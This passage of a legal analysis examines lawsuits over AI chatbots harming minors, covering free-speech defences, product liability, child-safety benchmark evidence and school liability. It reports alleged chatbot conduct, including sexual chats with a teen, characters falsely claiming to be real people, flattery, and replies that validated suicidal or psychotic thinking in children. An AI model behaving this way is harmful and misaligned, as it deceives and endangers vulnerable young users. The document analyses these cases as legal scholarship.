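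But Conway did not accept that the users had any such right to the chatbot's output. The company had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. She replied that the question was how they were similar. In her view, speech has to express something, and the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

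Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett thought that an algorithm written to remove posts with a particular viewpoint carries out a human choice. She doubted whether the same was true if the owners asked an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left it to decide what that meant. Conway found Character.AI's output closer to the AI tool example and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

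That wording leaves the question open, but several accounts of the order missed this. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, summarised it as finding that the outputs "are not protected speech". Courthouse News also reported that Conway had said the models were not speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights the words "at this stage". Conway could have changed her mind after hearing evidence, but the case settled before she had to decide.

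Conway's reasoning also has a gap. Barrett was asking when a platform is expressing itself, but Character.AI relied on its listeners' rights, and Conway did not fully explain why a reader's interest in a text should depend on a human having chosen the words. Garcia's lawyers answered that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker, and that here there was none (Law360, *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*). AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway was wrong and that the output is speech under the Supreme Court's video game decision.

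The strongest reason to protect chatbot output as speech is that a government could otherwise dictate what chatbots say. In *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that without protection a state could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. Appeal judges are likely to find that hard to accept, and could avoid it by treating output as speech while still allowing liability for some of it. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out in the same article that speech can also be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation.

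Barrett's distinction could also weaken the Raines' case. They want to prove that people at OpenAI decided how ChatGPT should talk to suicidal users. The better they prove it, the more ChatGPT's replies look like the result of a human choice, which Conway found missing in *Garcia*.

### The shooting suits against OpenAI

The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that the accused student, who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She also says OpenAI should have designed the system to alert someone that police might need to investigate. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

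OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could find online and did not encourage illegal activity (WUFT, 2026). That position fits a First Amendment defence well, since a student newspaper could print the same facts without fear of liability.

The widow told the court in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360. Her side presents the case as being about the system's design rather than ideas (Waagmeester, 2026, *Alleged FSU shooter was ‘co-conspiring’ with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges*). No ruling had been publicly reported by early December.

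The outcome may depend on how much the student told the chatbot. Tone accepts that courts distinguish a stranger who explains in general terms how people commit crimes from one who knows of a specific plan and coaches the planner through it. If the logs show only scattered factual questions, OpenAI has the stronger argument. The First Amendment matters less to the claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone, because failing to raise an alarm is not expression. On that claim, the company's stronger argument, made in its September motion to dismiss, is that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn.

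In April, families also sued OpenAI in the United States over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, thought those cases could settle whether chatbot conversations are protected speech. The US court may not decide that question, because OpenAI asked the judge in September to send the cases to Canada (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

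OpenAI described ChatGPT quite differently when it sought dismissal of an Illinois suit that accused it of practising law without a licence. It called ChatGPT a tool that predicts likely outputs and cannot "encourage conduct", Mealey's reported in *OpenAI* (2026). Plaintiffs will quote this to argue that nobody is speaking. That doesn't defeat the free-speech defence, because OpenAI can say that the rights belong to it or its users, not to the software. But it makes a defence based on the company's own expression more awkward.

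### When the listener is a child

Children have free-speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It refused to create a category of speech unprotected only for children, and found that the state's studies showed a correlation with harm but did not prove that the games caused it. Branum argues that a chatbot is interactive much as a game is.

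Sexual material is an exception, because states may keep minors from seeing content that is obscene for them, even if adults are entitled to see it. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. It applied a more lenient test than in *Brown*, reasoning that the law burdened adults only incidentally. The sexual conversations alleged in *Garcia* come closest to this exception. The lingerie pictures at Delevan Drive might not be explicit enough to qualify. Conversations about suicide do not fall under it, so a company would argue that a jury cannot hold it liable for them merely because the reader was 14.

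Families can reply that *Brown* concerned a ban on selling a whole class of games, while a jury in a liability suit judges what one company's system told one child. Courts in the older tort cases also assumed a capable listener. Tone relies on *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which Pennsylvania's highest court found no liability for taunting a man into jumping into a flooded trench where he drowned. The court reasoned that an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can disregard what he hears, which applies poorly to a depressed 13-year-old.

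### When the school requires the tool

The argument from listeners' rights seems odd when a school gives a child the tool. Emma's lawyers say she never sought out a chatbot, and a court may doubt that Google is defending her freedom to read. Google can answer that she chose to return to AI Mode thousands of times and that other students want to use it.

Tone suggests treating a chatbot's advice as cautiously as a stranger's. A tutor that a teacher tells the class to use is not much like a stranger. Tone acknowledges that professionals and other trusted speakers can owe a duty of care for what they say, and a family could argue that a vendor takes on such a role by selling software as a tutor. But the school's approval will not be enough on its own. Tone lists a failed claim over dangerous remedies in a nursing textbook, the kind of book that courses require students to read.

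Courts generally regard public bodies, including school districts, as bound by the First Amendment and not protected by it, so a district would rely on governmental immunity instead of a free-speech defence. A district also has wide authority over its own lessons, which makes it hard for a company to claim a free-speech right to keep its chatbot on school laptops.

### Challenges to child-safety laws

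Companies also use the First Amendment to challenge statutes before anyone enforces them. Courts usually ask first whether the law depends on what the speech says. If it does, the state must pass strict scrutiny by proving that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test. A law that applies regardless of content faces an easier one. NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, has brought most of the leading challenges, and it has targeted social media laws.

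Courts disagree about age checks and parental consent. A federal judge blocked Texas's age-verification law for app stores in December 2025, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025). In June 2026 another judge blocked Nebraska's age-check and consent rules but kept a requirement for a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, as MediaPost reported in *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The same month, the federal appeals court covering Ohio sided with the state over its restrictions on minors. Techdirt, which opposes such laws, blames *Free Speech Coalition* for encouraging courts to accept age checks well beyond pornography.

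Laws about product features have also had mixed results. In February 2026 a Virginia judge blocked daily time limits for minors, relying partly on *Moody* (DLA Piper, *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked*, 2026). In August a California judge refused to block a law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). A family could argue the same about a chatbot that adapts to a child, but this would be risky because Google could then say that the child supplied the output, and so revive its Section 230 defence.

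The Arkansas rulings are closest to an injury claim. Act 901 let parents sue platforms over content linked to a child's suicide, eating disorder or addiction to a feed, according to KTLO's *Judge temporarily blocks Arkansas Social Media Liability Law* (2025). Judge Timothy Brooks blocked it in December 2025. He reasoned that a law against pushing only "certain types of content" is content-based, according to MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*. In April 2026 a federal judge also blocked Act 900, finding that its strict liability for addictive practices was probably too vague, according to Mealey's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors’ Social Media Access Law* (2026). Ordinary negligence law does not single out speech on any subject, which helps families distinguish their claims from those under Act 901.

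Most of these rulings are preliminary, and higher courts can reverse them. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check and consent law while the case against it continued. No court appears to have ruled yet on a state law about chatbots and minors. The nearest AI case is xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images of people. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that the judge asked why the company had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent. Judging by the rulings so far, a chatbot law that requires parental controls should be easier to defend than one that bans chatbots from discussing a subject.

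### Which claims are most exposed

Claims based on an idea a chatbot expressed are the easiest to attack. The Habib family alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that a good person is bound to suffer. OpenAI could say that Stoic philosophers taught something similar and that no jury could punish a publisher for printing their work. The family would do better to stress that the system kept bringing a 15-year-old back to the subject, and that it did not stop the conversation or alert anyone when he wrote about ending his life.

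Claims about a product's design have a better chance than claims about what a chatbot said. In *Garcia*, Conway separated complaints about what the characters said from complaints that the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. She allowed the product claims only so far as they arose from defects in the app. Companies will cite the Netflix ruling in response. A useful test is whether the company could have fixed the defect without changing what the model may say. Adding an age check or an alert to parents passes easily. Training a model to flatter users less is a harder case, because that changes what the model says.

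Failure-to-warn claims also don't restrict the output. Conway let Garcia's claim continue because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger. But a state might not be allowed to dictate what a warning says. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring social media companies to tell minors about health effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). NetChoice has challenged Minnesota's warning labels, arguing that they turn companies into "mouthpieces" for the state, as Law360 reported in *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. Injury law is less intrusive because it lets the company choose the wording.

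Deception claims are probably the safest from a free-speech defence, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading statements made to sell a product. Families and states can sue over false promises of safety without asking a court to judge any conversation. Conway also allowed a claim over Character.AI's characters insisting they were real people. The family still has to show that the deception affected the child. Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the app's "therapist" was licensed, so Conway relied on the allegation that he thought the characters were real.

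## Product liability: product, defect and warning

A family that gets past Section 230 and the First Amendment still has to prove an injury claim. Strict product liability is the most attractive kind because the family does not have to prove that the company was careless, but it applies only to products. Judges developed its rules for cars, ladders and power tools, and chatbot companies argue that their chatbots are not products.

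### Books, charts and software

Many state courts draw on the Restatements, summaries of American law written by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Section 19 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count as products when they are distributed and used in much the same way as tangible goods. Services are not products.

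A chatbot fits the definition of a product poorly. The company distributes the same software to millions of people, as a manufacturer does, but the software is intangible and writes a new reply for each user, as a human adviser would.

Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had looked up in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit rejected their strict liability claim against the publisher because product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not the information in it. The judges also feared that authors would hold back if they faced liability without fault for every mistake. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no general duty to check what its authors write.

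Courts have applied the same rule to pupils hurt by school textbooks. In *Walter v. Bauer* (1981), a fourth grader in New York hurt an eye while doing a textbook science project with a ruler and a rubber band. The trial court refused to apply strict liability to the book, reasoning that it was meant to be read and that reading it had injured nobody. The court also worried about the effect on free speech. *Carter v. Rand McNally* (1980), a federal case in Massachusetts, also arose from a pupil's injury in a textbook experiment, but the court published no opinion, so later judges have little to follow.

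If an AI science tutor told a child to try a dangerous experiment, its vendor would cite *Walter*. The child's lawyers could answer that a teacher can read a textbook before the class does, while the tutor writes instructions for one child, often with no adult present. That makes the tutor more dangerous, but does not by itself make its words a product.

The precedents that most help the child involve aviation charts. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit upheld strict liability for a chart that pilots used to approach Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings of the same size, although one covered five times the distance of the other. An airliner using the chart crashed. The judges in *Winter* said such charts were highly technical tools, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use one. They added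 in passing that software might be a product when it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

On this reasoning, a chatbot could be a product for some purposes and not for others. A pupil who has it calculate how much acid to use in an experiment relies on it as a pilot relies on a chart, but its answer to a pupil who asks whether life is worth living is closer to a book, even if the answer is bad. The AI LEAD Act, a bill pending in Congress, would remove the uncertainty by classifying AI systems as products.

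### Design features and ideas in *Garcia*

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida tried to separate defects in an app from the ideas the app expresses in *Garcia*. Florida's Supreme Court has not defined "product", so Judge Conway looked at other decisions. She relied especially on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product for that claim because the alleged defect was in the app rather than in any idea it expressed.

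Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, so she let the product claims continue only where they concerned the app's design and not "ideas or expressions within the app". Sewell Setzer's injury came through conversations, but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

That step helps families a great deal, but an appeal court might not accept it. Every conversation with a chatbot depends on the chatbot's design, so a broad reading would eliminate the exception for ideas. A narrower reading would require the family to connect the injury to a particular feature, for example by proving that an age check would have kept a 14-year-old out. This reading seems easier to defend, and a jury would have to decide roughly the same question anyway when it considers cause.

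The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* overstates one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss. But the ruling has influenced how lawyers write complaints. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) list similar claims in wrongful death suits against Google and OpenAI and in an injury suit over a medical device.

Emma's complaint against Google contains both kinds of allegation. The lack of alerts, the withheld transcripts, and the AI feature she had not asked for concern design. The replies that allegedly convinced her that she had serious psychological disorders are much closer to ideas. Her lawyers could argue that they are challenging a tendency that Google trained into the model, which appears across thousands of conversations, rather than any single reply. Such a tendency is closer to a product defect than to an idea. But they would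 need evidence of it beyond Emma's transcripts, which cannot show how the model treats other children.

The pictures at Delevan Drive are an easier case because, although a picture is expression, the parent's complaint would be that the vendor gave nine-year-olds an image generator without an adequate filter.

### How courts have divided over social media

This question came up in families' lawsuits against social media companies before it came up in the chatbot cases, and two California judges answered it differently within about a month of each other.

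Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who manages the cases in California's state courts, dismissed the strict product liability claims in October 2023. She thought that rules made for standard goods did not fit platforms that are intangible and give each user a different experience. But she allowed the negligence claims to proceed, because a company can owe a duty of care in how it runs its business whether or not it sells a product.

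In November, Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who has the federal cases, refused to classify the platforms as a whole. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the companies had argued that product liability law could not apply because a platform is a service. The judge considered each feature separately, as she did for Section 230, and asked whether it resembled a feature of tangible property or was "akin to ideas, content, and free expression". She readily found that parental controls resembled a feature of tangible property, since many household goods have a lock to keep children out.

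Judge Kuhl's objection about personalised experience applies more strongly to chatbots, which write something different for every user. The feature-by-feature method avoids the problem because an age check or an off switch works the same way for everybody, whatever the model writes. The method also suits judges who do not want to rule on artificial intelligence in general in their first chatbot case.

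A family won at trial despite losing the product argument. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury returned a verdict totaling $6 million against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. This was one of Judge Kuhl's cases, so the jury found the companies negligent without any strict liability claim before it. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta later asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the young woman was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms. The award is not secure until the courts have dealt with such arguments, including on any appeal.

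The verdict suggests that jurors will accept that a design can injure a child's mind. It is less useful for predicting how they would judge a chatbot. A chatbot's maker could not blame other users' posts, but chatbots also lack some of the features the families attacked, such as the endless feed.

If a student's family cannot rely on strict liability, the main disadvantage is that they have more to prove. In a negligence case, the company can defend itself by showing that it tested the product sensibly and met the standards of the time. Under strict liability, careful testing is not a defense if the design was still defective. In practice, much of the evidence is the same, because a jury in either case will ask whether the company could have built something safer.

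### The two tests for a defective design

Courts use two tests, and some states allow a plaintiff to try both.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. California's Supreme Court restricted this test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a woman's ankles broke when a collision tore a wheel loose and crushed the floor of her car. The court held that the test applies only when jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience, and ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash.

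Google would say that training and filtering a language model is at least as technical as a wheel assembly. Emma's lawyers would answer that her school required her to use a laptop, and that parents do not expect the search engine on a school laptop to help a child plan her own funeral. A juror would not need an expert to agree. The argument is weaker for subtle harms, such as a tutor that does too much of a pupil's thinking, because people have no settled expectation of how much help is too much.

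A notice that the AI can make mistakes would lower users' expectations of its accuracy, but it would hardly warn a parent that the AI might tell a child how to hide self-harm.

Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. It considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and how much that design would have added to the product's cost or reduced its usefulness. States differ on what each side must prove. Under California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. The *Restatement (Third)* instead requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. A Texas statute likewise requires a safer alternative that was technically and economically feasible when the product left the company's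 control. North Carolina makes feasible alternatives central to most design claims.

The alternative design must be a safer version of the same product, so it matters how the product is defined. A family usually cannot offer "no chatbot" as the safer design if the product is a chatbot. But if the product is a search engine for schools, a search engine without a chatbot is a good alternative, and Google supplied one for more than two decades. Emma's lawyers therefore have good reason to describe the product as Google Search on a school account.

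Four possible changes to a school chatbot show what a jury would have to weigh.

**Age settings.** Torney reported that Gemini's school version treated a sixth grader and a high school senior the same. Common Sense Media said the consumer version for teenagers appeared to be essentially the adult version with more filters. It seems feasible for a model to adjust its replies to the age or grade on the account instead. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that KORA, the nonprofit whose tests Emma's parents cite, ran each model twice, once normally and once after telling it that the user was a child of a particular age. Every model improved, by 26 points on average, but the average gain on psychological and emotional safety was only 14 points. This alternative would therefore help a family like Emma's less than one whose child had received dangerous instructions.

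**Session limits.** The EdTech Law Center quotes a message from Emma, "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions". New York City's weekly caps on its pilot products show that limits are possible. Limits may also protect children from worse replies, since Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots often responded suitably to clear mental health questions in brief exchanges but did much worse in long conversations like those that teenagers have. But a crude limit could cut off a child in the middle of a crisis, and it would also interrupt pupils working on long assignments. A company could address both problems by ending open-ended personal conversations early and leaving schoolwork alone, if its software can reliably distinguish them.

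**Crisis alerts.** The alert that reached Emma's family is evidence that alerts were feasible on her school's system. In 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts to parents of teenagers with linked accounts. Alerts can cause false alarms and reduce privacy, and children who know about them may stop confiding in anyone. A jury might still think that an imperfect alert is better than none, particularly if the company already has software that detects talk of self-harm.

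Google can hardly argue that an off switch was impossible, since it has promised one for early 2027. The switch would also make causation easier for Emma's family to argue, because her school had already blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT and would probably have blocked AI Mode if Google had allowed it. Google will point out that anyone could choose to see only web links in its Advanced Search settings, as Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) notes. But that setting leaves the decision to the child.

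### What child-safety tests can prove

To show that a design is unsafe, a family needs evidence beyond its own child's transcripts, and independent testing is the obvious source. Emma's parents rely on KORA for this. According to Bot Mutiny, their complaint states that Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately 7% of the time.

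KORA tests a model in conversations with another AI system that plays a child. Each conversation normally has three turns. A third AI system grades the tested model's behaviour as failing, adequate or exemplary. The scenarios cover 25 risks, three age groups from 7 to 17, and ten reasons why a child might be asking. Software also writes the scenarios from a list of risks.

Herlin's summary of the results for 32 models supports the complaint's general claim. Google's Gemini 3 models did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average model failed in nearly half of all scenarios, and the average score for handling mental health was 28%. The summary gives no separate figure for Gemini 3 Flash, so the 7% figure rests on the complaint's account of KORA's data.

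The 7% may come from only about 43 tests. Emma's lawyers say elsewhere that the model failed "dozens" of measures of mental health and passed only three, and three passes would be 7% of about 43 if both descriptions refer to the same tests. With so few tests, the model's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Even 19% is below the 28% average, although the 7% and the 28% may not cover the same ages.

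After a man's family sued over his death in March 2026, Google pointed to a rival evaluation of self-harm scenarios in which Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test, according to Fortune (2026). That description fits CARE, a benchmark run by Rosebud, which makes an AI journalling app. CARE consists of five single-message scenarios, each repeated ten times. Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* reports no critical failures for Gemini 3 Pro, but critical failures in 20% of responses (ten out of 50) for Gemini 3 Flash. If Google meant CARE, the result is good evidence for Gemini 3 Pro, which is not the model Emma's parents blame.

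The Youth AI Safety Institute bases its ratings on human review and structured tests. It examined Gemini's school version in January 2026, including its responses on 13 mental health topics, and rated it "High Risk". The testers found that Gemini missed signs of psychosis and mania, and sometimes presented symptoms as strengths, for instance by calling them a "superpower". The institute gave the AI features in Google Search its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", after they failed in all five categories of severe harm it tested, including recognising suicide risk. The second rating matters more to Emma's case because her conversations took place in Search.

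A rating of this kind does not settle the question a jury must decide. The institute's eight principles, listed in Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessments*, include fairness, careful use of data and support for human relationships as well as safety, so a product could earn a poor rating partly for reasons unrelated to a child's injury. To use the rating, a family would need the underlying tests on suicide and mental illness.

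KORA's method has its own weaknesses. An AI plays the child, which KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use* acknowledges as a real limitation. Each conversation lasts three turns, far less than three months of use, which may make the model look better than it would in a long conversation, judging by what Common Sense Media found. The judge is usually a model made by OpenAI, which competes with Google and whose own models KORA also tests. When apgard built a youth mental health benchmark on KORA's software, it always used a judge that was not the model under test. Google's lawyers would also object that KORA tested the bare model, while AI Mode has Google's own instructions and filters around it. KORA has since begun testing whole apps, running 104 conversations through each app's real interface and making 22 checks of features such as sign-up and account settings. This is much closer to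 the product a jury would judge, but the apps are consumer apps, not school accounts.

Even the institute accepts that the field is young. Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* warns that a scoring guide can look thorough and still be "one team's judgment calls". A judge who doubts a method can keep expert evidence based on it from the jury, so these admissions may matter in court. A family's expert would do better to test the exact version of AI Mode that the child used, repeat the test many times, and have clinicians check the grades.

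If the court admits the evidence, a lower score than the company's previous model would be evidence that a safer design existed, though Google could answer that the newer model is better at everything else. Consistent failures across many simulated children would help show that one girl's experience was not a freak event. Published results also give the company notice. Google made its Classroom tab available to younger students in August 2026, after the institute had published its "High Risk" rating, and will have to explain why it considered the release safe.

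KORA's results came out in 2026, so they cannot show what Google's executives knew when the company released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025. A failure rate also cannot show that the model caused a particular child's illness.

### Is telling the school enough?

A product with an acceptable design can still be defective if its warning is missing or inadequate. A good warning does not excuse a bad design when a safer one was reasonably available, so Google could not defend AI Mode just by displaying a notice above it.

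In schools, it is difficult to decide who should receive the warning. The child uses the product, the parents are best placed to notice a change in behaviour, and the school is the company's customer. Emma's parents say they did not know she had access to Gemini, because she used it only on her school laptop.

Companies that sell to an organisation often argue that they need to warn only the organisation. California's Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about a supplier of raw asbestos. A supplier can meet its duty to warn by warning the buyer, or by selling to a buyer that already knows the danger, but only if it actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on. A vendor would be in a fairly good position if it gave the district specific information about its tutor's failures and the contract required the district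 to inform parents.

Google's position looks worse because some school leaders learned from the news that the Gemini tab was available to their students, and a company cannot reasonably rely on a principal to warn parents about a feature the principal doesn't know about. Announcing that a feature is coming also doesn't warn anyone about what it may do. But Google could argue that the institute's rating was public and that a district with its own technology staff should have known about it.

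Vaccine cases suggest that the duty may go further. Drug companies can normally warn the doctor and rely on him or her to advise the patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man developed polio after taking an oral vaccine at a mass clinic, and the Ninth Circuit held that the manufacturer had to make sure a warning reached the people taking it, because no doctor was weighing the risk for each of them. A district that turns on a chatbot for every account in a grade resembles the clinic. A teacher who chooses a tool for a particular class and watches how pupils use it is more like the doctor, though few teachers know which pupils are at risk of suicide.

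The family must also prove that a better warning would have made a difference. Conway noted in *Garcia* that under Florida law plaintiffs cannot bring a claim over the contents of a label they never read, or over a warning about a risk they already knew. But she did not require Garcia to show a history of obeying warnings. Some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, while California requires the plaintiff to prove it.

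In Emma's case, an on-screen warning might have done little, since she was already asking the chatbot how to stop using it. A warning to her parents could have led them to check the laptop or take it away at night. The school had already blocked two chatbots, which suggests it would have heeded a warning. Without an off switch, the school could only have hidden the AI with a browser plug-in, changed the search engine, or told the parents. Any of these might have been enough, and Google would have to explain why the school never had the information to choose.

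### Developer, vendor and supplier of a component

Strict liability applies to every business in the commercial chain that supplied the defective product, not just the one that caused the defect. A student's family can therefore sue the vendor even if the defect came from a model that another company trained.

The rule goes back to cases like *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964), in which California's Supreme Court held that Ford could not avoid liability for a defective car by blaming a supplier's part or work it had left to the dealer. *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) is a closer analogy to AI. The Ninth Circuit held the chart company Jeppesen strictly liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty landing procedure designed by the government, because Jeppesen had put the procedure into its own product. A tutoring vendor that blamed the model for what it wrote would be making much the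 same argument as Jeppesen.

Strict liability does not depend much on price. Courts can apply it to goods that a company gives away for commercial reasons, such as free samples, and Google gives schools some of its software free. A reseller that only passes on a vendor's software may have a defence in Texas and some other states, which protect sellers who had no part in the design.

A developer that licenses its model to a vendor is harder to classify, but it resembles a component maker, such as a company whose motor is built into another company's machine. Under Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and the combination was defective and caused the harm. It is not liable merely because someone else used a sound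 component in an unsafe product.

Conway applied these rules to Google in *Garcia*. She held that Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to a model that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and had supplied cloud computing that the app could not run without. Taking these allegations as true, Conway found that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* attributes the holding to the cloud infrastructure. If that were sufficient, nearly every cloud provider would be a component manufacturer. The allegation that the underlying model was built at Google gives the ruling a firmer and narrower basis.

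Eric Goldman, who says he is not a product liability specialist, suggested on his blog that the discussion could extend to any developer that offers a language model for use in other companies' products. It is plausible that all such developers can expect to be sued, but his suggestion goes too far if it means that they are all liable.

A developer's best defence is that its general-purpose model was sound and the vendor failed to adapt it for children. KORA's finding that models behave better when told the user's age supports this, because the vendor writes the instructions and could have included the age. *MinorBench* also supports it. The study compared six models under different standing instructions and found that their refusal of requests unsuitable for children varied substantially. The vendor's lawyers would argue from the same results that if one line of instruction makes a model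 safer for children, the developer could have built in that caution for any school customer. The gains on psychological safety were smaller, and the failures that remain despite the instruction suggest a defect in the model itself.

Juries would need to know what each company did. A developer that sells access to a model through an automated sign-up and never learns what the customer built has probably not taken a substantial part in integrating the model into the product. A developer that helped tune the tutor, reviewed its instructions, or advertised the model as suitable for schools faces a much greater risk of liability. The contract and emails between the two companies will usually settle this, so a family that sues only the vendor should ask for them early.

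Garcia also argued that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had reported the dangers of the earlier model. Few developers will have such a close history with a vendor.

A school district is usually outside the chain of distribution because it does not sell software and courts generally treat education as a service. A family would therefore have to bring other claims against a school.

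Which company a family sues may depend on which one can pay. Henson argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* that ordinary business insurance leaves some injuries caused by algorithms uncovered, because policies do not typically cover mental and emotional harm. A small tutoring company could be strictly liable for a child's breakdown but have neither the insurance nor the savings to pay damages. The family would then need a claim against the AI's developer, and whether it had one would depend on the rules on component makers.

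## What schools are liable for, and what their contracts shift

A school district that did not make or sell an AI tool can still be liable for careless supervision. Most states expect school staff to be as careful as a sensible person in charge of the same children would be. In *Dailey v. Los Angeles Unified School District* (1970), a 16-year-old died after a play fight at lunchtime while the teacher who should have been watching was in an office. California's Supreme Court let a jury decide whether the supervision was careless, even though the boys started the fight themselves.

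The law is unsettled on how far this duty covers a conversation with a chatbot. A teacher can see a fight across a gym but cannot read thirty screens at once, so a family would have a stronger claim if it challenged decisions that adults made beforehand.

The choice of tool is an obvious basis for a claim. A district that let nine-year-olds use Gemini after the Youth AI Safety Institute had rated it "High Risk" would have to explain why. It could answer that it had little time. Jiang reports that Gemini reached younger students in August without the vetting that schools normally give a new service, and Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told her that districts had to decide almost immediately whether to prohibit it. But Torney notes that Google had announced a similar default a year earlier and then dropped the plan. District technology staff therefore had some reason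 to expect the change.

Configuration mistakes are easier to prove. If a district meant to keep the Gemini tab from under-18s but put a fourth-grade class in the wrong group, a jury could see the error without an expert. A district's own rules can also help the family. Ohio now requires every district to have an AI policy, and a school that ignored its policy would have trouble arguing it had been careful.

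Schools are most exposed to liability when they fail to act on a warning. In *Eisel v. Board of Education of Montgomery County* (1991), friends of a 13-year-old girl told school counsellors that she intended to kill herself. She denied it when the counsellors asked, and they did not tell her parents. She died away from school. Maryland's highest court held that counsellors who know of a child's suicidal intent must make reasonable efforts to prevent the death, which can include warning a parent. Other states are less willing to impose this duty. In *Rogers v. Christina School District* (2013), Delaware's Supreme Court found no general duty to prevent a suicide at home, but allowed a claim that the school had broken a state rule on notifying parents of a crisis.

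An alert from monitoring software is much like the friends' warning in *Eisel*, except that it leaves a record of when it arrived and who received it. A district that receives thousands of alerts a week will argue that most were false alarms, and a jury would have to decide whether its system for sorting them was reasonable.

### School laptops at home

Much of the alleged harm to Emma happened late at night, when no teacher was on duty. California's Education Code generally protects a district from liability for a student's safety off school property, unless the district has specifically assumed responsibility or failed to take reasonable care of a student who was, or should have been, under its direct supervision. In *LeRoy v. Yarboi* (2021), a California appeal court applied this protection to school officials after a bullied boy took his own life at home.

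A family could argue that a district assumed responsibility when it required the laptop, chose its software and monitored the account around the clock. The district would reply that monitoring is a precaution and does not mean it assumed responsibility. It might add that otherwise, schools that monitor for danger would face more liability than schools that don't.

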